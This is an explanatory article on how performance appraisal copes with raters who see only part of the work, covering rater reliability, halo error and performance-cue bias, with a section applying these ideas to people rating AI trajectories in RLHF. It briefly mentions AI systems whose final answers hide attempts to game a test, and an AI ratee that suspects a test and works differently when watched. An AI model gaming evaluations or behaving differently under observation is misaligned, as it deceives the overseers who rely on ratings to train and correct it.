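# How workplace performance appraisal handles evaluators who see only part of the work

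## What is a performance appraisal, and what does its evaluator see?

A performance appraisal is a formal judgement of how well a person has done their job over a set period, usually a year. The person's supervisor typically makes it by scoring them on several rating dimensions, which are separate aspects of the work such as teamwork or technical quality. Some organisations also ask colleagues, subordinates or the employee for scores. Psychologists call whoever gives a score the rater and whoever receives it the ratee. They have studied appraisal for about a century, and have always had to allow for raters who have their own jobs and do not watch most of the work they score. People who rate the work of AI systems often don't see most of it either, and developers train the systems on their ratings.

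On some appraisal forms, the rater ranks employees against one another, but most research concerns forms on which the rater scores each person against a described standard, often on a scale of five to nine points. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a committee's review of the evidence, treats the rater and the form as a single instrument because the form can't measure anything without a rater. The committee cites a survey that found 20 uses for appraisals and reported that most organisations pursue many of them at once. The familiar uses are deciding pay and promotion, but supervisors also use appraisals to give feedback, and researchers use ratings to check whether a hiring test picks people who later do well.

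In 2026, new rules let the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) impose a standard distribution of ratings across federal agencies, as its director announced in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026). Supervisors still assess each employee and document the results, and the ratings affect promotions, awards, discipline and retention, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. OPM told employees in a briefing that agency leaders will compare ratings across work units so that similar performance earns similar scores. Those leaders will usually have seen even less of the work than the supervisor did and will have to rely on written records.

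### From the work to the form

Until about 1980, most researchers tried to improve ratings by improving the rating form. Research then shifted to how raters think. Favero and Ilgen (1983), in *The Effects of Ratee Characteristics on Rater Performance Appraisal Behavior*, were among those who treated a rating as information that a person acquires, stores and later retrieves. Their experiment used a videotape of a hospital nurse called Kate. In one scene she is late taking a patient for an x-ray and apologises to the head nurse, explaining that she thought she had time to finish the morning's blood pressure readings first. Suppose the head nurse must rate Kate's organisational ability at the end of the year.

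An evaluator has to be present to see the work, and that takes time from other duties. Favero and Ilgen gave 114 pharmacy students the role of head nurse, along with other work such as a drug inventory and a staff schedule. The students could not take this work into the room where the tape played, so after the first ten scenes, which everyone watched, each further minute of viewing left one minute less for paperwork. Among students free to decide how long to watch, those who had read that Kate, the person being rated, was a "social activist" type watched less than those who had read a few traits that suggested no type. Longer viewing was associated with more accurate ratings about a week later. The description did not by itself make a significant difference to accuracy, though, and because students chose their own viewing time, the conscientious ones may have both watched more and rated better.

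Supervisors also see an unrepresentative sample of the job. The National Research Council discusses an analysis of 14 studies in which employees' job knowledge counted for twice as much in supervisors' ratings as their performance on hands-on samples of the work. One explanation, from the psychologist Robert Guion, is that supervisors and employees mostly meet to talk, which reveals more about what people know than about what they do.

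Next, the head nurse has to judge why the x-ray was late. Kate may be disorganised, or the ward may have been short of staff that morning. Her apology makes disorganisation seem more likely, because in it she blames her own planning.

The head nurse probably does not remember the scene for long. The National Research Council describes research suggesting that supervisors turn behaviour into judgements about traits, and remember the judgements. So she remembers something like "a bit scattered". When she answers questions about specific behaviour on the form months later, she may infer the behaviour from the trait.

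Evaluators also lose information when they recall what they saw. Studies that Favero and Ilgen review found that people come to remember behaviour that fits their impression of a person, and sometimes remember fitting behaviour that never happened. But another study they cite found better memory for behaviour that contradicted the impression, provided the observer attributed it to the person rather than the circumstances.

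The head nurse reaches a judgement by comparing what she recalls with a standard, and standards differ between organizations. The National Research Council gives the example of a mechanic who would get one rating in the armed forces, where military bearing also counts, and a different one for the same work at a car dealership. The head nurse then writes down a number, which may differ from the one she has in mind. In one set of Navy interviews, most raters said they considered the consequences of a rating before filling in the form.

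Questioning the head nurse closely might still correct an error in these last steps, but it can't reveal events she never saw, and her memory may have filled those gaps without her noticing.

### Agreement and accuracy

The easiest check on a set of ratings is interrater reliability, the correlation between two raters' scores of the same people. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when one rater's scores don't help predict the other's. Rating accuracy is how close the scores come to a true score, which is either already known or set by well-informed experts.

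The two can differ completely. Suppose two supervisors rate the technical quality of four technicians' work from 1 to 7. Both know the technicians mainly from a weekly meeting, where Ben and Dan speak fluently and Ana and Carla do not.

| Technician | True score | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dan | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The supervisors' scores correlate with each other at 1.0 because the supervisors sat in the same meeting. Each supervisor's scores have zero correlation with the true scores and miss them by two points on average.

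Disagreement between supervisors can also mislead. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, describes one supervisor who knows an employee from client work and another who knows the same employee from logistics. If the employee is better at one than the other, the supervisors' ratings should differ, and both may be right. This complicates the usual reading of the standard estimate of reliability between supervisors, about .52, as a sign that half of a rating is error.

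Accuracy also comes in several kinds. Supervisor 1's average score is 4, which is the true average, so this supervisor is perfect on what psychologists call elevation. But the same supervisor scores zero on differential accuracy, which is the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores across ratees. Borman, in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979), preferred differential accuracy because the usual aim is to rank people correctly. He cites evidence that the kinds are only weakly correlated, so a claim that a method "improves accuracy" is hard to assess without knowing which kind the researchers measured.

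### Why accuracy studies need a script

Workplaces have no equivalent of the table's column of true scores. The National Research Council calls the lack of an independent criterion the largest constraint on research into whether appraisals are valid. A search through more than 50 years of publications found only 23 studies that compared supervisors' ratings with counts of output or errors, an apparent substitute for such a criterion. The average correlation was .27 after statistical corrections, and it is unclear whether the ratings and counts concerned the same aspects of the job.

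Hands-on tests come closer to measuring job performance, but they are expensive. The US military expected to spend over $30 million developing performance measures, including hands-on tests, and giving them to about 9,000 troops in 27 enlisted occupations. Even a good test shows what people can do while an examiner watches, which may differ from what they do on a normal workday.

Researchers who want true scores therefore write the performance themselves. Borman prepared 16 scripts, half showing a manager with a disgruntled subordinate and half showing a recruiter interviewing a candidate. He set in advance how good each performer should be on each dimension, using experts' estimates of how strongly the dimensions correlate in real life. Actors performed the scripts on videotapes lasting five to nine minutes. Fourteen experts then studied the scripts, watched the tapes and rated every performer,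 and Borman took their mean ratings as the true scores. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977) reports that the experts' agreement was very high, with a median of .97, and that their mean ratings tracked the levels written into the scripts, with a median correlation of .91. After the true scores were set, 146 students watched the tapes and gave the ratings whose accuracy Borman wanted to measure.

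These true scores are still opinions, and some of the experts had written scripts or acted in the tapes, though they did not rate their own performances. The scores are credible because the experts had access to everything the performer did, and because their ratings tracked the preset levels even though none of them knew the averages, spread or intercorrelations of those levels.

The design limits what can be learned about unseen work. A student who watches a short tape from beginning to end and rates it straight afterwards has missed almost nothing, has forgotten little and has no other duties. Favero and Ilgen added the paperwork and the delay of several weeks because they thought most experiments left out these ordinary conditions of appraisal. Doing well in a standard accuracy study therefore shows that a rater can judge complete evidence, but not how well the same rater would do with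 a tenth of it.

### Three models of what a rating contains

*Explaining the Weak Relationship Between Job Performance and Ratings of Job Performance* (Murphy, 2008) sorts the explanations for poor ratings into three models, each with its own remedy.

In the one-factor model, a rating is the ratee's performance plus random error. Researchers correct for this error when they estimate how strongly a hiring test relates to true performance. They divide the test's correlation with the ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability, a calculation called the correction for attenuation. If the test correlates .25 with ratings whose reliability is .52, the estimate is .25/√.52, or about .35. Jackson and colleagues note that .52 has become the common reliability figure to use. In this model, work that a rater happened to miss is part of the random error, which would average out with more raters.

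In the multifactor model, many things besides performance affect ratings. The rater's memory, the rating form and the nature of the job can all push scores in a consistent direction, and so can a one-sided view of the work. Murphy's remedy under this model is to isolate and reduce these influences. Adding raters does not help if they all see the work only at the same weekly meeting.

In mediated models, these influences affect the written rating through the rater's goals. The rater forms an opinion, then decides what to write after considering the rating's likely consequences. Better observation would make the opinion more accurate but might not change the written score. Murphy concludes that raters need both the tools and an incentive to be honest, and that organisations would have to remove the penalties for honesty.

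Each model adds something to the one before, so an organisation could have all three problems at once. The one-factor model is convenient, and studies of reliability mostly assume it, but it cannot account for the four technicians. Their supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 1.0, so the correction changes nothing, and the model implies that the ratings reflect only performance. The model also has trouble explaining the finding that supervisors' scores follow job knowledge more closely than hands-on work. For work that raters only partly see, the multifactor model is a better starting point.

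### The rater of an AI system

A person who rates an AI system is also a rater in this sense, and the program is the ratee. The system's work on a task forms a trajectory, the full sequence of states it meets and actions it takes. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgements on such work, defines a trajectory as an ordered list of messages, calls to software tools and the tools' outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each output. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring output. Developers use the scores to adjust the AI system towards outputs that people would favour, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets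 out. An employee can ignore an appraisal, but training pushes the system towards whatever earned the rating. Raters can sometimes read the whole trajectory. For *OSReward* (2026), a test set built from the work of agents that operate computers, three annotators each went through every screenshot, thought and action before judging a trajectory. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that this is expensive when a trajectory runs to hundreds of steps, and *Transect* (2026) describes evaluations in which agents produce millions or even billions of tokens, the word fragments that such systems read and write. At that length the rater often gets only the final answer, or a log that nobody has time to read, and a final answer can hide abandoned strategies, odd behaviour and attempts to game the test.

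## How much better do ratings get when evaluators see more of the work?

Two raters tend to agree more about an employee they have known for a year than about one who started last month. Rothstein (1990), in *Interrater Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, measured the difference using ratings of 9,975 supervisors in 79 organisations, whose service ranged from two weeks to more than 20 years. The direct manager and a second person well placed to judge rated each supervisor. Nobody recorded how much work these raters had watched, so Rothstein used months of service as a stand-in for opportunity to observe, which is how much of the ratee's relevant work a rater has been in a position to see.

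Interrater reliability is calculated across a group of ratees, so Rothstein compared groups that raters had observed for different lengths of time. The raters scored both duties and abilities, and reliability correlated with the logarithm of months observed at .73 for one set of ratings and .65 for the other. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of observation time adds the same amount of reliability, so going from one month to 12 adds as much as going from 12 months to 144. Rothstein found that the relationship was strongest in the first 12 months.

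The .73 and .65 measure how regularly agreement rises with time, and agreement itself never gets that high. Rothstein estimated that it levels off at about .55 for ratings of duties. *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014) reports this figure alongside similar estimates from other studies. If raters disagreed only because each had seen too little, they would keep moving towards perfect agreement as they saw more, so something else must cause the disagreement that remains after the first year or so. Carelessness is unlikely to be the cause, because a supervisor's ratings of the same people on two occasions correlate at about .81. Two supervisors may have different standards, or may know the employee from different parts of the job.

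Borman (1978), in *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings*, found a similar result under much better conditions. His raters knew the two jobs very well, had ample opportunity to observe the performers and used an advanced rating form, but they still fell well short of perfect agreement.

Rothstein's ratees also make up most of the 14,650 people used to calculate the standard reliability estimate of .52. That estimate therefore averages over long and short acquaintance, and it probably overstates the reliability of ratings from a supervisor who has supervised a new employee for two months.

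### What else changes in the first year

Over those months, raters see more of the work, but employees may also become easier to tell apart. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects something both raters see, so it depends on how much the employees really differ. Suppose the variance of each rater's private errors is always 1.0. If the real differences among new employees have a variance of 0.5, reliability is 0.5/1.5, or .33. If the real differences among experienced employees have a variance of 1.1, reliability is 1.1/2.1, or .52, although the raters have become no better at judging.

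Rothstein tested for this by correcting the reliabilities for differences in the spread of scores. After the correction, length of exposure no longer helped to predict the reliability of the duty ratings, and it helped very little with the ability ratings. This seriously qualifies her main result, and summaries that give only the .73 and .65 leave it out. But managers who have barely seen a new employee may give a middling score to be safe, which would narrow the spread. Correcting for the spread would then hide a real effect of exposure.

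Another possibility is gossip. Raters who work in the same building talk to each other, and after a year they may share an opinion of an employee without having seen any more of the work. Shore, Tashchian and Forrester, in *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance*, showed that co-workers' opinions can affect a rating. They asked business students to play the supervisor of a fictitious subordinate whose performance was either good or poor, and gave some of them invented ratings from one or three co-workers. The students who had these peer ratings scored the poor performer higher and the good performer lower. Two real supervisors who heard the same opinion from colleagues would probably shift in the same direction, so their ratings would agree more but might be less accurate.

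The long-serving employees in Rothstein's data were also different people from the newcomers, since some of those who started with them had left or been promoted. *Agreement in personality trait ratings* avoids this problem because the researchers followed the same 131 people, in 29 small groups, for six months. Group members rated one another on seven personality traits, first within a week of meeting. Their agreement about two traits, conscientiousness and emotional stability, increased during the first eight weeks, but it did not increase for any trait after that. An early rise followed by a plateau therefore does not depend on who leaves. But members of small groups also talk to one another, so shared reputation could still explain the results of both studies.

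### Does accuracy rise too?

To test whether raters who see more are also more accurate, researchers need something to compare the ratings with. MacLane, Cucina and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisory opportunity to observe moderates criterion‐related validity estimates*, used hiring tests. Supervisors in several occupations and organisations reported how much opportunity they had to observe each employee. Ratings from supervisors with the most opportunity correlated more strongly with employees' scores on a biodata measure, a questionnaire about a person's background and experience. A second study using a test of cognitive ability found the same result.

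Gossip is a weaker explanation for this, because what supervisors tell one another doesn't affect an employee's test score. The evidence is still indirect, because supervisors who spend more time with people may mainly learn who is clever. The National Research Council's review had already found that job knowledge weighs more heavily in ratings than hands-on performance does.

*Relevance of Rater-Ratee Acquaintance in the Validity and Reliability of Ratings* (Freeberg, 1967) describes an older experiment that varied how raters knew one another. Freeberg put strangers into groups of three. Some groups worked on mathematical tasks together and others socialised, and then the members rated one another on three cognitive skills. Ratings from the groups that worked together had good validity for all three skills, meaning that they matched the skills they were supposed to measure, and were most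 valid for mathematical ability. Ratings from the groups that socialised had no validity.

Freeberg also used observers who could only see the groups and did not know what the tasks were. Even these observers rated the working groups with some validity, though less than the members did. How well raters agreed was unrelated to how valid their ratings were, so a researcher who measured only reliability, as Rothstein did, could not have told which kind of acquaintance made ratings more valid.

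*Influence of prior acquaintance with the ratee on rater accuracy and halo* (Van Scotter, Moustafa and colleagues, 2007) also found that prior acquaintance helped. In this study, 104 US Air Force officers rated four colleagues who each gave a briefing of six or seven minutes, and the researchers compared the scores with expert ratings. The 26 officers who already knew at least one briefer rated more accurately and more favourably. The researchers did not assign acquaintance at random, and their measure of it was too crude to show whether these officers knew the briefers' work or only the briefers themselves. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that familiarity only makes raters kinder.

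Raters also have to remember what they have seen, and work they see later can alter that memory. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched an average lecture followed by two good or two poor ones. Those who rated the average lecture after a delay rated it higher if the later lectures were good than if they were poor. In an annual appraisal, a supervisor who watches closely in November may therefore misjudge work done in March.

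The accuracy of ratings also depends on why the evaluator was watching. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy of immediate and delayed performance*, 182 people watched videotaped lectures either to appraise the lecturer or to learn the content, and gave their ratings immediately or up to seven days later. Both the purpose and the delay affected how accurately they rated the lecturer's behaviour and how well they recognised what they had seen. Most supervisors watch their staff for reasons other than appraisal, such as getting a job finished, so a supervisor who has worked with someone for a year may have observed much less of their performance than that length of time suggests.

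### Too few tasks, or the wrong ones

Ratings based on only part of the work can be wrong because the rater sees too little, because the part they see is unlike the rest, or because people work differently when watched. More observation reliably fixes only the first problem.

Suppose an employee completes 100 tasks in a year and does 70 of them well. A supervisor who sees ten tasks at random will on average find that seven are good, but could easily see eight or nine good ones, or only five or six. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the supervisor's estimate, is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 percentage points. It falls to 13.8 after correcting for the fact that the ten come from only 100. If the supervisor sees 40 tasks, the standard error with the same correction is below six points.

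Now suppose good tasks are three times as likely to reach the supervisor as poor ones, perhaps because satisfied clients write in and dissatisfied ones go elsewhere. The expected share of good tasks among those seen is then (70 × 3)/(70 × 3 + 30 × 1), or 87.5%. The table compares the two situations as the supervisor sees more tasks.

| Tasks seen | Random view: expected share good | Random view: standard error | Lopsided view: good and poor tasks expected | Lopsided view: expected share good |
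|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 13.8 points | 8.75 and 1.25 | 87.5% |
| 40 | 70% | 5.6 points | 35 and 5 | 87.5% |
| 80 | 70% | 2.3 points | 70 and 10 | 87.5% |

In the bottom row, the supervisor has seen four-fifths of the year's work, including every good task, and the rating is still 17.5 points too high. The supervisor will also be more confident than before, with some reason, because 80 tasks is a lot of evidence. A second supervisor who relies on the same client letters will agree with the rating.

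If the supervisor knew how much more likely they were to hear about good work than poor work, the correction would be easy. With a ratio of three to one, counting each poor task three times turns 35 good and 5 poor into 35 and 15, which is 70% good again. But supervisors seldom know the ratio, and it probably differs between employees. If it were the same for everyone, it would raise all the scores without changing their order. When it differs, a worse employee can score higher than a better one. The supervisor can expect to see about 82% good work from a colleague who does only 60 tasks well but whose good work is three times as visible as their poor work, and 70% from the better employee whose tasks are seen at random. Some employees arrange this advantage deliberately, but it can also arise from where they happen to sit.

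Boscardin and colleagues (2016), in *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability*, analysed ratings from clinicians who saw different parts of the same work. In a simulation, new medical graduates played a junior doctor on a busy ward. Each graduate saw five simulated patients, ordered tests, consulted a supervisor and then spent 30 minutes presenting diagnoses and plans. Three clinicians rated each graduate on seven aspects of competence. One acted as the supervisor, one listened to all the conversations between supervisor and graduate, and one saw only the final presentation. The 25 clinicians rotated through these roles at random, so differences between the roles were unlikely to be due to some clinicians being stricter than others.

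The clinicians who saw only the presentation gave lower scores for teamwork, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and for communication with colleagues, by 0.48 points. Most of the teamwork and communication had taken place before they arrived, but they scored both aspects anyway, apparently without assuming the best about what they had missed. Scores on the other five aspects did not differ significantly by role. The teamwork result only just reached statistical significance, and there is no true score to show which clinicians were right. Still, the gaps appeared in the aspects one would expect a final presentation to reveal least.

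The researchers also added each rater's role to their statistical model, but this raised the reliability of the communication ratings only from .78 to .80. Knowing how much a rater saw helps explain some of the disagreement, but it can't make up for what the rater didn't see.

### Being seen at the office

Office workers can also benefit from being seen at work even when the observer learns nothing about their work. Elsbach, Cable and Sherman (2010), in *How passive 'face time' affects perceptions of employees*, studied passive face time, their term for time when others see a person at work without interacting with them. From interviews with professional office workers, they concluded that observers take people seen during normal hours to be dependable, and people seen in the evening or at weekends to be committed.

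Elsbach and Cable (2012), in *Why Showing Your Face at Work Matters*, then tested whether observers unintentionally infer traits from seeing someone at work. Managers read descriptions of employees and later had to recall which traits the descriptions had listed. If a manager remembered the word "committed" from a description that mentioned only late hours at the office, the researchers counted this as an unconscious inference. They report that managers were 9% more likely to attribute "dependable" and "responsible" to people seen at work during normal hours, and 25% more likely to attribute "committed" and "dedicated" to people seen there outside those hours.

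These traits matter because they commonly appear on appraisal forms and influence promotions and raises, according to UC Davis, where Elsbach is a professor. Remote workers may therefore be at a disadvantage both because supervisors see less of their work and because they don't get the appearance of reliability that office staff get from being seen at their desks every day. Many remote workers try to compensate, and 83% of those in the research sent regular status reports by phone or email.

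The experiments show that managers misremember traits in written descriptions. Elsbach and Cable infer from this that remote staff may get lower ratings, smaller raises and fewer promotions than equally productive colleagues. The inference is plausible, but the experiments did not measure any of those outcomes. Remote work has also become much more common since 2012, and a manager whose whole team works from home has no one in the office to compare them with.

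Elsbach and Cable advise employers to avoid rating traits and to judge remote staff on output, such as the number of projects completed or an expert's evaluation of their quality. They also warn that co-workers are as prone as managers to these inferences, so adding their ratings may not help. The advice fits Freeberg's finding about groups that only socialised. Extra contact with a person improves a rating when it reveals something about their work, and seeing signs that they stayed late at the office reveals very little.

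### Work done while someone watches

Even a large, representative sample of work can mislead if people change their behaviour for the observer. In 1988 the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli distinguished typical performance, what people will do day to day, from maximum performance, what they can do when they try. Performance approaches the maximum when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only for a short time. Most people can motivate themselves under those conditions, so differences between them come mainly from ability, whereas on an ordinary day they also come from effort.

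Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this by giving 138 people the dull job of looking up the prices of computer parts on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes. Each participant worked alone on a computer with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left, explaining only if asked that he or she was "just checking how you're doing". The software recorded everything the participants did.

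| | Before the visit | During the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Output during the visit was a quarter to a third higher than at other times. The participants worked harder but did not use better search strategies. Their effort declined steadily while they were alone, but not while the experimenter was in the room. An evaluator who judged the session by those five minutes would have overestimated how much people normally got done, and more visits of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

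The visit also changed what the results measured. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated .50 with output during the visit, but only .33 before it and .25 after it. The share of time that people spent on the task mattered less during the visit, because almost everyone was working. An evaluator may learn more about who is capable from a short, obvious visit than from an hour of unobserved work, but will learn less about who can be relied on over a year.

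Being watched raises some people's performance more than others', so supervisors who rank people on what they observe can get the order wrong. Across the studies that have measured both, typical and maximum performance correlate at about .42, so the people who do best under observation are often not the people who do best on an ordinary day. The length of the observation made little difference to this correlation, which suggests that longer visits would not solve the problem. But the correlation varied with the complexity of the task and with whether the study took place in a laboratory or a workplace.

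*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, advised employers to give raters the scale several weeks in advance so that they could observe people with the relevant abilities in mind. It also noted that people behave more typically when they do not know they are being rated. Giving out the scale early is easy, but keeping people unaware of the rating is much harder when employees expect an appraisal every year, when monitoring software records their work, or when the ratee is an AI system that suspects a test.

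## How does an overall impression fill in what was not seen?

Appraisal forms usually ask for a score on every dimension, including those the rater had no chance to observe. The clinicians who saw only the junior doctors' final presentations still scored their teamwork, and supervisors are often in the same position. When raters have no evidence about a dimension, the score most likely comes from their general opinion of the person.

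The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this tendency the halo effect in 1920, after studying ratings from the US Army. Officers had scored their men on physical qualities such as voice and bearing, and on intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his results for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Eight judges also rated the cadets' flying ability, a highly specialised skill, and these scores correlated .67 on average with scores for general ability as an officer.

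Thorndike thought such correlations were "too high and too even". He expected physique to reveal little about intelligence. He also expected some pairs of qualities to correlate much more closely than others if the scores were accurate, but intelligence correlated almost as strongly with physique as with leadership. He concluded that the officers thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and could not "treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" (quoted in CiteOriginal). He had no true scores for leadership or character to check the ratings against, so his argument rested on plausibility.

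### True halo and halo error

Some of the correlation between dimensions is real. People who are good at one part of a job are often good at others, since ability and effort help with most tasks. Psychologists call this correlation true halo, and they call what the rater's overall impression adds to it halo error. *Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988) describes a common way to measure halo error, which is to subtract the average correlation among the true scores from the average correlation among a rater's scores on the dimensions.

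Workplaces don't have the true scores. Suppose a supervisor has watched four engineers' technical work closely and scored it without error, but has hardly seen them work with colleagues. The table shows the supervisor's scores, from 1 to 7, and two possible sets of true scores for the engineers' teamwork.

| Engineer | Technical quality (rating and true score) | Teamwork rating | True teamwork, case A | True teamwork, case B |
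|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Farid | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Grace | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Hugh | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation with technical quality | | .89 | .89 | 0 |

In case A, the true scores correlate as strongly as the ratings do, so there is no halo error and every teamwork rating is right. In case B, technical quality and teamwork are unrelated, so the whole .89 correlation between the ratings is halo error. Grace, the best colleague of the four, gets the same teamwork rating as Farid, the worst. Someone with only the ratings could not tell which case applied.

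Researchers studying halo often had only the ratings. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four measures of halo. Some researchers calculated the correlations between dimensions, while others looked for a single factor behind those correlations. Others measured how much a person's scores varied across dimensions, or tested whether a rater scored particular people higher or lower overall than other raters did. None of these methods uses true scores, so none can reliably separate case A from case B.

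### How the impression gets into the scores

In the general-impression model, the rater's overall opinion pulls every score towards it. In the salient-dimension model, one striking quality influences the other scores, as when a fluent speaker gets high marks for planning, or a fluent AI system for accuracy. In the inadequate-discrimination model, the rater fails to tell the dimensions apart and might treat "initiative" and "drive" as the same thing. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared the three and found the general-impression model the most defensible. The layout of the form may also contribute. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 report that the correlation between ratings of two traits seemed to vary with the distance between them on the page.

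The effect of an overall impression depends on how much other evidence the rater has. Saal and colleagues describe two forms of halo distinguished by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the strong form, a general evaluation changes judgements for which the rater already has enough information. In the weak form, it only fills in missing information and settles ambiguous cases. The strong form appeared in an experiment where students watched an instructor behave coldly. They found his personal attributes irritating and believed that these attributes had caused their dislike of him, when in fact their dislike had made the attributes seem irritating. But the weak form probably matters more in appraisal, because a supervisor who sees a tenth of someone's work will lack information far more often than have enough of it.

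To fill a gap, a rater also needs a belief about which traits go together, for instance that punctual people are careful. The psychologist William Cooper argued in 1981 that such beliefs shape the correlations in ratings. As Tallarigo recounts, Cooper asked people how similar job dimensions were, and in two studies the dimensions they thought similar also correlated in ratings. His third study used Borman's videotapes, which came with true scores. In that study, the pattern of correlations in the ratings matched the true pattern more closely (.89) than it matched people's beliefs (.55).

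The raters in the third study had just watched the complete performance, which may be why the facts influenced their ratings more than their beliefs did. Studies that found the reverse usually had people rate from memory, between a day and six months later. Researchers have also linked this distortion to raters knowing little about the job or the ratee. *Under What Conditions Are Observed Intercorrelations Greater Or Smaller Than True Intercorrelations?* provides further evidence that beliefs matter less when people have watched the work. In this study, 145 people saw tapes with either high or low true halo. The level of true halo helped explain the correlations in their ratings, but their beliefs about which dimensions were similar did not.

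The amount of halo error depends partly on the situation, including what the rater got to see, rather than only on the rater's habits. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that halo error was only moderately stable even when raters judged the same people in the same scenes. When the scenes or the people changed, the stability coefficient fell to about .20, and it was also very low in real ratings of teachers.

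### Remembering behaviour that never happened

Some of the clearest evidence that raters fill gaps comes from experiments that give them false feedback on results. Barry Staw started this work in 1975. In his experiment, 60 students worked in groups on a financial puzzle for 30 minutes (described in Moody, 2005, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*). Staw then told each group that it had done quite well or not too well, regardless of how it had done. Students who heard good news rated themselves and their group more favourably. Another 60 students, who had only listened to and read a description of a group at work, showed the same pattern. Psychologists call this the performance-cue bias.

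*Using a source monitoring technique to reduce the effects of performance expectations* (Evans, 2002) studied how an overall impression affects reports of specific behaviour. Students watched a 14-minute video of five men building a bridge from ropes and planks to get themselves and a box across water. Before the video, each student heard that experts had placed the group in either the 90th or the 10th percentile. Afterwards, the students marked which of 40 listed behaviours had occurred in the video; only 20 had. The table gives the average results for the 112 students who had no special instructions, after Evans adjusted the rates slightly to avoid values of exactly zero or 100%.

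| Behaviour on the list | Reported after good news | Reported after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Effective, in the video | 68% | 45% |
| Effective, not in the video | 23% | 9% |
| Ineffective, in the video | 57% | 72% |
| Ineffective, not in the video | 22% | 41% |

All the students saw the same video, but those who expected a poor group reported seeing 41% of the ineffective behaviours that never happened, nearly twice the rate among those who expected a good one. Those who expected a poor group also missed more of the effective behaviour that did happen.

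False news could change what people remember or how they answer when they don't remember. Evans used two measures to separate these effects. Memory strength is the share of real behaviours that a student reports minus the share of absent ones. For ineffective behaviour, it was .34 after good news and .31 after bad, so both groups were about equally able to tell what had happened from what had not. The decision criterion estimates how often a student says yes when unsure, and is the rate of false reports divided by one minus memory strength. For ineffective behaviour, it was 37% after good news and 62% after bad. For effective behaviour, it was 45% after good news and 15% after bad.

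The news therefore mainly affected the students' guesses. Students who heard good news remembered the video slightly better overall, but the improvement was no greater for behaviour that matched the news. When Evans told other students to report only what they could picture, most of the bias disappeared, which suggests that raters had been reporting behaviours because they felt familiar.

Moody combined 43 comparisons of this kind, with 4,013 participants. On average, raters who heard good news gave scores 0.65 standard deviations higher than raters who heard bad news. The gap was 0.98 on scales that asked for an evaluation and 0.52 on measures of behaviour, so asking about specific behaviour removes only about half the bias. The gap was at least as large when the news came after the observation (0.77) as when it came before (0.55). News that arrives afterwards cannot have directed the raters'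 attention while they watched, so it must have affected how they remembered or judged what they had seen.

How much the raters saw also seems to matter. Moody cites an experiment by Rush, Thomas and Lord (1977) in which false news had a significant effect on ratings by people who had seen no behaviour. The following year, Lord and other colleagues gave people plenty of relevant behaviour to observe, and the effect was very small. This fits the idea that raters use the news to fill gaps, but the two results come from separate experiments. Moody recorded how much behaviour the raters in each study saw, but gives no combined result for it.

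All the participants in Moody's analysis were undergraduates in laboratories, and nearly all rated strangers. A supervisor who has worked with someone for years has more evidence to weigh against a single piece of news. But supervisors hear such news constantly, and Evans lists references, résumés and earlier appraisals among its sources. A supervisor who knows that an employee missed a sales target may "remember" poor preparation they never saw and report it on the form, where it looks like an observation.

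### How much of the correlation is real?

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that halo error was common, inflated the correlations between dimensions, and did harm. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the evidence in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* and judged every part of this view wrong or problematic. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices to measure outcomes in applied research, because the consequences of halo error were often unclear and researchers had not managed to separate it from true halo. If the correlations between dimensions fall after a company introduces a new form, the ratings may have become better or worse.

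An earlier experiment supports part of their case. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of tapes in which the true correlations differed widely. The correlations in the ratings differed much less, and only extreme differences in true halo reliably affected them. Raters overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small, so they did not appear to inflate correlations as a general rule.

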